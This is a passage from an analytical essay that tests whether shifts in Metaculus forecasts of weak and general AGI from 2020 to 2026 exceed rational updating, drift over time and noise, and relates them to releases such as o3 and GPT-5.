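Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

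The test requires a probability rather than a median date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster unless we know something about the scale of the possible outcomes. Median dates have the same problem because there is no limit to how late AGI could arrive. Probabilities avoid it because they always lie between zero and one.

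Fitting a log-normal curve to each set of Metaculus quartiles gives a probability of AGI by the end of 2030 of 53.5% in February 2025, 39% in October 2025 and 51% in mid-2026. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.145² + 0.12² = 0.035. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), was 0.249 at the start and 0.250 at the end, so the forecasts moved a fair amount without reducing uncertainty.

A swing of this size is consistent with rational updating. A rational forecaster who starts at 53.5% should expect total movement of about 0.25 by the time the answer is known, about as much as seven such swings would produce. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a forecast starting at 50%, rational updating has less than a 5% chance of producing movement above 2.69. Their numerical work suggests the true cut-off is nearer 1.31, or about 37 swings of this size. The three readings leave out the weekly changes between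 them, but at roughly one percentage point a week, those would add less than 0.01.

The end of 2030 is also a poor date to test. The factor 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%, so the test can't detect an error in a revision that starts at 50%. A date by which forecasters gave AGI a 20% or 80% chance of arriving would be more informative.

Pooling many questions gives the test more power. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in reported probabilities always adds movement, but in their simulations, errors spread over a range of 20 percentage points added only about 8%. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after they removed very rapid price changes.

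*Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, an analysis of 5,335 questions from March 2023, applied the same measures to Metaculus. It concluded that the data do not rule out rational updating, either overall or for the 199 questions about AI. This is limited evidence for rational updating because it relies on the average result of testing each question separately, and forecasts on a single question rarely move enough to reject the hypothesis. The analysis also averaged each question's ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, which Augenblick and Rabin advise against because such averages can vary wildly. The average for the AI questions was −3.92, whereas rational updating should give 1.

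Augenblick and Rabin recommend dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction, which gives a different result. For all questions the ratio is 0.0238/0.0191, or about 1.25, close to what they found among geopolitical forecasters. For AI questions it is 0.0219/0.0144, or about 1.5, which taken at face value means that about a third of the movement in AI forecasts was excess. But some of the questions had numbers or dates as answers, and the test has no reliable scale for those. The published averages also don't show how much of the excess could be chance.

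## Testing the lengthenings of 2020 to 2024 and the rebound after o3

Metaculus medians moved later, or seemed to, three times before 2025: during 2020 and 2021, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in late 2024, amid reports that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The table shows the results of the procedure for each period, with dashes where the surviving readings don't provide a figure.

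| Episode | Start | Latest date reached | Size | Duration | Drift allowance | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, 2020–21 | 2032 | 2047 | 15 years | 14 months | 4–19 months | 100% within about six months |
| General AI, 2021 | — | — | — | About a year | — | — |
| Weak AI, 2023–24 | January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months | 21 months | 21–32 months | 0% by July 2026 |
| General AI, late 2024 | — | — | — | About five weeks | About 1 month | — |

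### Weak AI from 2032 to 2047

The weak-AI median for these years can only be traced through people who happened to write it down. Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* on 12 April 2022 that the median had just fallen six years, to 2036. One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that it had been 2032 in August 2020 and had climbed as high as 2047 by October 2021. Another reader gave 2032 for November 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), an issue of Scott Alexander's newsletter, gave 2036 for February 2021, partway through the climb.

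Alexander's recollection, quoted in the New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022), is similar. He recalled that the median was 2033 in 2020, hovered around the 2040s for a year or so, and was back at 2033 by mid-April 2022. The blog continued to track the median for the rest of 2022.

| Date of reading | Weak-AI median | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | The Decoder |
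| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | Leong (comment) |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 15 | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | Leong (comment) |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | 21 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | Leong |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 10 | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 7 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 5 | New Savanna |

From its low to its high, the median moved 15 years later in about 14 months. Those months passing without AGI explain little of the move, because forecasters had put very little probability on the year ahead. In February 2021, the middle half of the forecast ran from 2029 to 2059. A log-normal curve of that shape would drift four months later over the episode, and spreading the probability evenly between the quartiles gives a drift of 19 months, so at least 13 years of the move must have another explanation.

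Noise could explain a larger shift. The readings from 2025 and 2026 suggested a weekly spread of about 2% of the remaining wait, which is 4.75 months for an average wait of 19 years. The readers who described this episode picked its lowest and highest points from a chart about 117 weeks long, so the spread should cover the whole chart: 4.75 × √117, or 51 months. The lengthening exceeds the threshold of 2.24 times that spread, about nine and a half years.

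But the panel was much smaller then. Leong's readers counted 284 forecasters in March 2022, whereas the noise estimate comes from a panel of up to 1,900. In a panel of N forecasters, the median depends mostly on the newest forecasts, numbering a few times √N, so sampling error should shrink roughly with the fourth root of N. That would make the smaller panel 1.6 times as noisy and put the threshold at about 15 years, slightly more than the lengthening. However, a smaller panel also receives fewer new forecasts each week, which should reduce the weekly movement. As a rough check, New Savanna's readings show the median moving slightly later twice between 19 June and 3 July 2022, by weekly equivalents of 2.8 and 0.4 months. The 2% rule predicts a typical change of about 1.65 months, which suggests the panel was perhaps 20% noisier than today's, not 60%. Two changes are too few to be sure, but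 the rise of 2020–21 was probably more than noise.

The later rise could still have come from a change in who was forecasting. Only about 20 people had answered the question in early 2020, so the starting figure of 2050 meant little. The low of August 2020 came soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more capable than its predecessors, and the people most excited by it may have been the ones who joined. If so, the rise would partly reflect less excited people joining later. Individual histories would show whether the early forecasters changed their minds. A few such histories exist outside Metaculus. For example, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Daniel Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018.

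No one recorded a convincing reason for the rise, either. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. In a later discussion, another reader remembered 2021 as a year of steady evidence that larger models worked better, which should have moved the date earlier.

### The fall of 2022

Whatever caused the 15-year lengthening, it was reversed in spring 2022. The median had fallen by 11 years by 12 April and by all 15 by 21 April. Alexander attributed the fall to the announcements of DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions, and the language models PaLM and Chinchilla.

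People at the time suspected panic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had published a despairing post at the start of the month, and Alexander worried that alarm was spreading through an insular community. The number of forecasters had jumped from 284 to 354 in a month. On 19 April, New Savanna's author saw the median move from November 2032 at about two in the afternoon to 14 June 2032 before five. By the next morning it was 6 February 2032, and a shift of nine months in under a day reflects who was logging in.

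Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) offers a way to check this, because it asked people to predict what date the site's best forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. It opened in July 2020, a month before the general-AI question existed, so it presumably refers to weak AI. When it closed on 26 April 2022, its 81 participants expected that date to be May 2035. On 1 July, the top forecasters' date was June 2030, about 15 months later than the whole crowd's date that week. If newcomers' panic had produced the fall, the top forecasters should have stayed much nearer the old date.

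The general-AI question followed a similar path, though the size of its lengthening is unknown because the median's starting value is unknown. A chart in the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) shows the median drifting later through 2021 and then dropping. 80,000 Hours puts the median about 50 years away in 2020, or around 2070, and The Decoder puts it at mid-2057 in early 2022. Both figures fit a rise during 2021 only if the median first fell a long way in the months after the question opened. The later drop is better documented. According to a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), the median was 2045 on 20 April 2022, about 12 years earlier than The Decoder's figure.

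Readers of the chart also disagreed about when the fall began. The reader who saw the inverted V placed the break in December 2021 and was puzzled, because the impressive models appeared from February onwards. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* includes a reply from a reader, dsj, who thought the series was too noisy to date the break to a month and pointed out that some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from late 2021. The weak-AI readings support dsj. That median fell about five years between October 2021 and early 2022, or about two spreads for a wait that long, which is borderline for a fall measured from the peak. The turn may have come that early, but only the April drop, when the median fell ten years in a few weeks, is unmistakable.

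### The drift after GPT-4

By March 2023 the general-AI median had fallen so far that readers began to extrapolate it. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a straight line fitted to the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year, so the forecast date would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since 2022 fell by 16 years per calendar year, which moved the match to 31 October 2023. The reader who fitted the second line acknowledged that the choice of model can decide the answer.

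The fall stopped at about that time. The Decoder's early-2023 figure for weak AI was January 2026, about 2.8 years away. A later copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* gives a median of 11 December 2026, with quartiles of 10 September 2025 and 5 October 2029. One record dates this copy to 21 December 2024 and another to 28 January 2025. If the earlier date is correct, the median moved eleven months later in just under 21 months.

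The median was only 2.8 years away, so the drift over 21 months should have been large. Without allowing for that drift, comparing the two dates makes it look as though forecasters lost a little confidence once the excitement over GPT-4 faded.

The Decoder gives no quartiles for early 2023, so estimating the drift under a log-normal curve means borrowing the spread of another weak-AI forecast:

| Shape of curve | Probability of weak AI by 21 December 2024 | Drift |
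|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 35% | 21 months |
| Log-normal, spread as in February 2021 | 33% | 21 months |
| Log-normal, spread as in April 2022 | 35% | 25 months |
| Log-normal, spread as in December 2024 | 37% | 32 months |

The drift in every row is about twice the actual move or more. A log-normal would drift by only eleven months if its middle half ran from about November 2024 to January 2028. That range is proportionally much narrower than the middle half of any of the three recorded forecasts.

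The subtraction therefore leaves a negative number, which means that something other than elapsed time moved the weak-AI date 10 to 21 months earlier. At this short distance, the 2% rule gives a spread of about six months for the whole period, so the hidden shortening is between two and four times the spread. A shortening at the low end of that range could be noise, but one at the high end probably isn't.

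The low point may have been earlier than January 2026. On 24 March 2023, Leong described weak AI as "a little over two years" away, which suggests mid-2025. The play-money market page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* quotes a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025, recorded on an unknown date. If the low point was mid-2025, the lengthening was about 18 months, still less than the 21 months expected under a constant hazard.

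Forecasts that people stopped updating can't explain the result. The number of forecasters grew from 747 to 1,554 over the period, so under Metaculus' weighting any forecasts untouched since early 2023 would together have carried less than a hundred-thousandth of the total weight. But this also means that the two medians come from largely different forecasts, and possibly from different people, so the hidden shortening could be due to newcomers who expected AGI sooner than the people they displaced.

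According to Wiblin, the median forecast for general AI was October 2031 in early 2023 and July 2031 at the start of 2025. It moved three months earlier over a period in which drift alone should have made it one to three years later. Here too, forecasters grew more confident even though the date barely changed.

The weak-AI lengthening has not reversed when measured by calendar date. The median was 2 May 2027 in the copy of the Metaculus page stored in July 2025 and 3 September 2027 in the July 2026 copy, both later than December 2026. There is no reason to expect a lengthening that comes from elapsed time to reverse. Counting it as a lasting change of view would get the direction of the change wrong.

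### Slowing gains, then o3

Developers had improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, but in November 2024 reports circulated that this was bringing less improvement than before. EA Forum's *AI forecasting*, a list of posts on the subject, shows that by about mid-November readers were discussing whether deep learning was "actually hitting a wall", after remarks by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

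OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Like its predecessor o1, o3 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its most surprising result was on FrontierMath, whose problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days. It scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, o3 scored 71.7%, while the previous best in the figures forecasters had was 55%.

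The survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so it collected forecasts both before and after o3 was announced. It asked for the best benchmark scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was below 24%, a score that o3 exceeded about a year early. Forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally higher on the other benchmarks too.

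The survey had 421 respondents, but the before-and-after comparison is between different people, and those who responded after a dramatic announcement may already have been more excitable. OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The model had five attempts at each problem when it scored 71.7% on SWE-bench, so Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score.

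Even so, the higher expectations proved reasonable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the survey's overall medians with the results. FrontierMath ended the year at 40.7%, against a forecast of 40%. SWE-bench ended at 80.9%, below the forecast of 88%, and Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, ended at 82%, well above the forecast of 62%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on the benchmarks didn't show which group was right about AGI.

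Metaculus forecasts may have lengthened in November and December 2024, and they shortened afterwards. The possible lengthening is too poorly recorded to count as more than noise. No dated copy of either question survives from October or November, so there is no starting value, and the weak-AI copy of 21 December cannot be compared with an earlier reading from that autumn. Even a complete series might not have helped. About five weeks passed between mid-November and o3, and a general-AI lengthening over that period would have had to exceed about six months, after allowing for drift, to stand out from ordinary fluctuation.

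One undated pair of Metaculus readings may reflect a larger move to later dates. A stored copy of the site's page about top forecasters, which displays the current medians of the two AGI questions, shows 3 February 2027 for weak AI and July 2033 for general AI. These match none of the dated readings from 2025 or 2026, so the copy may come from 2024. If it does, the general-AI median had moved 21 months later since early 2023 before coming back. Roughly a year and a half of drift could account for most of that move, and without a date it can't be connected with the November reports.

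The shortening is easier to measure. The median fell 15 months, from Wiblin's July 2031 to the Metaculus reading of 22 February, despite a month or two of drift toward later dates. The spread over those seven weeks is 4.6 months, so the move is about three and a half spreads. If Wiblin's figure describes the median just before o3, the interval is nine weeks and the move is still about three spreads. Either way, it is too large to dismiss as ordinary fluctuation.

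It is less clear that o3 caused all of the shortening. Wiblin notes that in January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were giving dates a few years away. Forecasters heard these statements in the same weeks that they saw o3's scores. Calling the shortening a rebound also assumes that timelines had lengthened beforehand. The readings show a sharp shortening at the turn of the year, which may or may not have reversed a small lengthening in November.

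### Where the median stood in early 2025

Accounts of 2025 start from different forecasts. Wiblin starts from July 2031, but by early February the median was around mid-2030, with quartiles of 28 December 2026 and 27 March 2039.

The simplest explanation is that both figures are right and the median was moving earlier. By 22 February it had moved further, and both quartiles had also moved earlier. An error in a single reading would not produce that pattern.

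A February 2026 review by 80,000 Hours gives some support to the higher January figure. It reported that Metaculus forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, each two years later than a year before, which implies a median of about 2031 in early 2025. This support may not be independent, because 80,000 Hours also publishes Wiblin's podcast and may have used the same reading. The review's whole-year figures can't distinguish one week from another, and Wiblin doesn't give the exact day when the median stood at July 2031, so the speed of the fall is less certain than its size.

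July 2031 is the right starting value for measuring how far forecasts moved over the calendar year. The calendar determined when that reading was taken, so a lengthening measured from it has to exceed only the lower threshold. April 2030 is the right starting value for measuring how much of the enthusiasm after o3 later disappeared, but because it is the lowest reading on record for those months, a lengthening measured from it has to exceed the higher threshold.

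## The 2025 lengthening on Metaculus and its rebound in 2026

Besides April 2030 and July 2031, another possible starting value for 2025 is 1 January 2032. That was the general-AI median on a copy of the Metaculus page from 22 December 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o3. Few forecasters could have reacted to o3 by then, so this is close to their view before the announcement. Over the next nine weeks the median moved 21 months earlier, to April 2030, and a 43-month lengthening is measured from that low point.

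The table draws on archived copies of the Metaculus page, two medians that Wiblin recorded (at the start of 2025 and in late January 2026), and the spring 2026 copies on Longterm Wiki. The last column gives the interquartile range where it is known.

| Date of reading | General-AI median | Years remaining | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 | July 2027 – April 2043 |
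| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 | — |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 | November 2027 – December 2041 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| November or December 2025 | August 2033 | 7.7 | — |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | — |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | — |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | — |
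| 21 April 2026 | June 2032 | 6.2 | — |
| By 26 July 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.3 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

The August 2033 median comes from an undated Metaculus page. The weak-AI question had 568 comments on that page, up from 565 on 30 October 2025 and below the 592 on 20 March 2026, so the page probably dates from soon after October.

### Measured from the low point

Between 22 February 2025 and late January 2026, the median moved 43 months later in 49 weeks. Passing time accounts for 11 to 28 of those months, depending on the curve. To count as more than noise, the rest has to exceed 2.24 spreads, because the start is the lowest reading of the period and the end is the highest. The table shows the remaining movement in spreads if the median ordinarily moves one month a week, two months, or the working estimate of 1.75.

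| Curve | Drift (months) | Left over (months) | Spreads at 1 month a week | At 1.75 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 11 | 32 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Log-normal, median and upper quartile | 14 | 29 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Log-normal, all three points | 19 | 24 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Weibull | 24 | 19 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Even spread | 28 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If the median ordinarily moves by one month a week, the lengthening passes the test under every curve except the crudest. If it moves by two months a week, the lengthening passes only under a constant hazard, which fits the February forecast badly. The three-point log-normal leaves 24 months of lengthening, enough to pass if the median ordinarily moves by less than about one and a half months a week. The estimated range for that movement was 1.2 to 2.2 months a week, so the result under this curve is uncertain.

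At the working estimate of 1.75, a random walk would produce a rise this large about one time in ten. That is some evidence of a real change, but it does not meet the 5% significance threshold.

### Measured from the winter before

The case for a real reversal is much weaker if the starting median is July 2031. The median then moved 28 months later in 56 weeks. No quartiles survive for that starting forecast, but a log-normal with the same proportional spread as the December 2024 forecast would drift 17 months later in that time, which leaves 11 months of lengthening beyond drift. The lower threshold of 1.64 spreads applies to this start, and it equals 12 months if the noise is one month a week and 21 months at the working estimate. The lengthening falls short of both thresholds, though only narrowly at the lower noise level.

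The December 2024 forecast includes all three quartiles, which makes it possible to project how its median would have moved over time if nobody had learned anything new. A log-normal fits the quartiles well, since the gaps above and below the median imply similar standard deviations (1.42 and 1.48). The table compares the projected medians with the actual ones.

| Date | December 2024 forecast, aged | Actual median | Difference (months) |
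|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | January 2032 | April 2030 | −22 |
| 9 August 2025 | August 2032 | July 2032 | −1 |
| 30 October 2025 | January 2033 | June 2033 | +5 |
| Late January 2026 | June 2033 | November 2033 | +5 |
| 21 April 2026 | October 2033 | June 2032 | −16 |
| By 26 July 2026 | April 2034 | November 2030 | −41 |

At its latest, the median was only about five months later than the aged December forecast. That is less than half a spread at the working estimate, and less than one spread at one month a week. The quartiles were also close to the aged forecast. On 30 October 2025, the lower quartile on Metaculus was October 2028, compared with April 2028 in the aged forecast, and the upper quartile was June 2045, compared with spring 2045.

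Forecasters became much more optimistic in the two months after o3 but had lost that optimism by August. They ended 2025 about as confident as someone who had made the December 2024 forecast and then ignored the news for a year. The lengthening was mostly a reversal of the previous winter's shortening, and the rest was due to the passage of time.

Few individual forecasters can have followed exactly this path. The number of forecasters rose from 1,437 in December to 1,741 in August, enough that forecasts left unchanged since December would have carried only about 2% of the weight. The winter's optimism may also have come largely from newcomers. Sixty-two people joined between 22 December and 22 February, and if nobody else had updated, they would have held 56% of the weight. In that case, some of the "reversal" would reflect a few dozen people excited by o3 losing influence on the median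 as others joined after them.

### GPT-5 came late in the rise

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wiblin describes a story, popular among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed AI progress had more or less stopped. The dates don't fit well with that disappointment as the cause of the lengthening.

By 9 August, the Metaculus median had already moved 27 months later, to July 2032, which was about 70% of the rise up to the end of October. A two-day reaction is possible, since the weak-AI median once moved nine months in less than a day, but dozens of people would have had to submit new forecasts almost at once.

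Two less certain records suggest that most of the rise came earlier still. The Metaculus page about top forecasters gives undated medians of July 2033 for general AI and 3 February 2027 for weak AI. These are more likely to date from June 2025 than from 2024, because a search index lists the page under 26 June 2025 and the weak-AI median falls between the readings of December 2024 and July 2025. The introductory article *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives a general-AI median of 2033 as of July 2025.

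If both are right, the median moved later by more than three years, before anyone outside OpenAI had assessed GPT-5, and then moved about a year earlier by 9 August. A swing of that size within six weeks would be another large jump in the series and make the higher estimates of ordinary fluctuation more believable.

The same procedure can be applied separately to the months before and after the release:

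- From 22 February to 9 August, the three-point log-normal drifts about eight months, leaving 19 of the 27. The threshold for 24 weeks, with the low point picked afterwards, is also about 19.
- From 9 August to 30 October, the median moved another 11 months later. Drift accounts for between one and five of those, leaving six to ten. The threshold for 12 weeks with fixed dates is about ten.

The later move is hard to distinguish from noise, so GPT-5 may have shifted the forecast by several months or not at all. The earlier move is at least borderline distinguishable from noise, and almost all of it happened before GPT-5's release.

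The weak-AI question gives even less evidence that GPT-5 mattered. Its median on Metaculus was 2 May 2027 on 18 July and, according to a later copy of the Metaculus page, 19 April 2027 on 31 August. The forecast date moved forward by 13 days over a period that included the release, although the passage of six weeks should have pushed it back by at least a month. Only 11 people joined in between, so the new model doesn't seem to have attracted many new forecasters to the question either.

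*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how a year of steady progress could lengthen one forecaster's timeline without any single failure. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August. The time horizon, as estimated by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate.

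The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the long-run figure of about 210, but without the large jump that Greenblatt had allowed for. Anyone who had shortened a forecast because of o3 could have gradually concluded that this jump wasn't happening between March and August, when the Metaculus median moved most.

### The turn came months after the models that usually get the credit

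The Metaculus median moved later, from June 2033 at the end of October 2025 to November 2033 in late January 2026. Many accounts of the rebound begin with the November releases of Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but the median kept moving later for another two months after them.

That final rise of five months probably doesn't mean that forecasters were unimpressed. Over 13 weeks, drift would have moved the median one to six months later, and the median typically fluctuates by about six months anyway. The readings fit a plateau from October to January, but they are also consistent with some good news in November and December, whose effect drift could have hidden.

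The Metaculus median was at its latest date, November 2033, when Wiblin recorded it on 29 January 2026. Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were already widely used and were evidence against so late a date. Many people outside Metaculus had come to think that these tools were overcoming AI's difficulty with working on its own.

The median then had its first unmistakable fall, moving 14 months earlier in six and a half weeks to reach September 2032 by 15 March. One spread over a period that long is about four and a half months, so the median moved by more than three spreads.

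In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave reasons that fit this delay. They wrote that AI agents' programming had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Besides Gemini 3, they had added results for two later models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a revised version of METR's time-horizon data that showed a faster trend. Someone watching those results would have had more reason to shorten a forecast in March than in November.

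Forecasters updating at different times would also have delayed the median, so the November models could have started the rebound despite the lag. They are less likely to explain all of it, because 19 of the 36 months by which the median moved earlier came after 21 April, when those models were five months old.

One archived copy, dated 20 June 2026, gives February 2033 for general AI, eight months later than the April reading. If the copy's date is right, forecasters moved their estimates later in May and June, then 27 months earlier in the roughly five weeks before the July reading.

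But archives sometimes store old pages under new dates, as happened with the October 2026 copy. A median of February 2033 also falls between the readings of 26 February and 15 March, so the copy may show the median from early March. This seems more likely than two sudden swings.

Whichever path it took, the rebound is much clearer statistically than the lengthening was. The median moved 36 months earlier in at most 25 weeks, and the news behind that move also had to offset four to six months of drift, for a total of at least 40 months. That is about eight spreads if weekly noise is one month, four and a half if it is 1.75 months, and four if it is two. Even if weekly noise were three months, which would treat the sudden fall of early 2025 as ordinary, the total would be 2.7 spreads and still pass the test.

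Forecasts on related questions moved in the same direction. The median Metaculus forecast for the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 91.4% on 20 March 2026 (according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page) to 96.5% by July.

Metaculus also has a question on how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. Its median fell modestly, from 32.8 months in October 2025 to 28.1 in the July copy. Elapsed-time drift barely affects this forecast, because the interval hasn't started yet.

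### How much was undone, and how long it lasted

The share undone and the date at which half of the lengthening had gone both depend on the starting value.

| Starting value | Lengthening (months) | Share undone | Half undone by | Back at the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2030 | 43 | 84% | Probably May 2026 | Not by the July copy |
| July 2031 | 28 | 129% | 15 March 2026 | Between 21 April and 26 July 2026 |
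| January 2032 | 22 | About 160% | Early March 2026 | Between 21 April and 26 July 2026 |

For the April 2030 start, the halfway date is late January 2032. On 21 April 2026 the median was still five months later than that. A straight line from that median to the one in the July copy crosses the halfway date in mid-May. The crossing moves to late April if the July copy actually dates from mid-May, or to early July if the awkward June copy is dated correctly.

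The 84% understates how far opinion moved, because it isn't adjusted for drift. A forecaster who made the February 2025 forecast and learned nothing over the next 17 months except that AGI hadn't arrived would have had a median of October 2032 by late July 2026 using the three-point log-normal, or September 2031 using a constant hazard. The actual median was November 2030. Even if the July copy dates from mid-May, its median was at least seven months earlier than the February forecast adjusted for drift. On this comparison, the rebound more than reversed the lengthening, even when measured from the lowest possible start.

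The lower quartile rebounded much less than the upper quartile. Between February and October 2025, the lower quartile moved 24 months later, and by July 2026 it had moved back only seven months. The upper quartile moved 86 months later and then moved back 104 months.

The July forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI within 1.7 years and a 75% chance within 10 years. In February 2025, the corresponding figures were 1.6 and 13 years. Forecasters had regained their earlier confidence about the near term and thought very late dates less likely than before. The middle half of the forecast covered less than nine years, compared with almost seventeen the previous October.

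The duration can be measured in several ways too:

- From the lowest reading to the highest, the median moved later for eleven months.
- It stayed later than July 2031, where it had started the year, for at least eight months and at most seventeen. The gaps between readings prevent a closer estimate.
- The expected wait was longer than the 7.0 years of December 2024 for only four to seven months, beginning between August and October 2025 and ending around early March 2026.
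- The median was later than the aged December forecast for less than seven months, somewhere between 9 August and 26 February.

The lengthening lasted about a year by calendar date, but about half a year by either measure that accounts for the passage of time.

The latest Metaculus reading, from the July copy, may already be out of date. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Metaculus median needed to move only another seven months earlier to return to April 2030.

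### Why weak AI kept moving later

In early 2026, the weak-AI median was still moving later, although the general-AI median had started moving earlier. This seems at first to contradict this account.

| Date of reading | Weak-AI median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 |
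| November or December 2025 | 19 November 2027 | 2.0 |
| Early 2026 | 20 February 2028 | About 2 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 |
| Copy dated 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 |
| By 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1.1 |

The first date comes from a Metaculus copy that another record dates to January 2025. If the June copy really shows the forecast from early March, the median reached 23 June 2028 at that point and was already moving earlier by 20 March.

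The median date moved 16 months later between December 2024 and March 2026. But 15 months had passed, so the median forecast put weak AI about two years away at both dates. This pattern is expected if forecasters kept the same estimate of the chance that weak AI arrives in any given month, assuming it hasn't arrived already. If that estimate had fallen, the median would have moved even later. The shift can therefore be explained without forecasters having lost confidence.

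The steepest part of the rise is slightly harder to dismiss. Between 31 August 2025 and 20 March 2026, the median moved 12 months later in 29 weeks. A constant hazard accounts for almost seven of those months. If ordinary fluctuation is 2% of the wait, the remaining five are about 2.2 spreads, just under the threshold that applies when the low point is picked afterwards. Under a log-normal fitted to the August quartiles, the passage of time alone would have moved the median 20 months later, more than the actual 12.

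The question's tests might explain why the forecast didn't move in response to better programming agents. A trader on the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. A company can sell an excellent programming agent that has never played a 1980s video game. Once AI has nearly all the necessary abilities, the date depends on when somebody combines them in one system and demonstrates it. The chance of that may be about the same each year, which would keep the median two years away.

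That explanation is plausible, but most of the divergence can be explained without it. From 30 October to 20 March, the general-AI median moved ten months earlier. After adding back drift, the news behind that move accounts for a shift of 12 to 15 months, or about 15% of the wait. The same proportion of weak AI's two-year wait is only three or four months, while passing time alone would have moved the weak-AI median almost five months later over those 20 weeks. The same good news could therefore have moved the general-AI median ten months earlier and left the weak-AI median slightly later. The weak-AI median actually moved six months later, which leaves four or five months that the special tests might explain, though ordinary fluctuation could account for some of that.

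By July the two questions agreed again, with the expected wait on each about 44% shorter than on 30 October 2025. The wait for general AI fell from 7.6 years to 4.3, and the wait for weak AI fell from 2.0 years to 1.1. The medians moved by very different amounts between 30 October and the July copy, 31 months earlier for general AI and only six weeks earlier for weak AI.

This also makes it less likely that the rebound came mainly from news about robots. Only the general AI question includes the robotics test, so a breakthrough in robotics should have shortened its wait much more than the other question's. If the July copy dates from mid-May, the two proportions are 41% and 34%. Robotics news could then explain more of the rebound, but most of the change would still have to come from something the questions share.

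## Forecasters who published each change of mind

A series of dated forecasts from one named person can prove that the person changed their mind, which a Metaculus median can't do because the people behind it keep changing. Named forecasters also tend to give reasons, so readers can connect a change to a particular argument or result without guessing from the dates.

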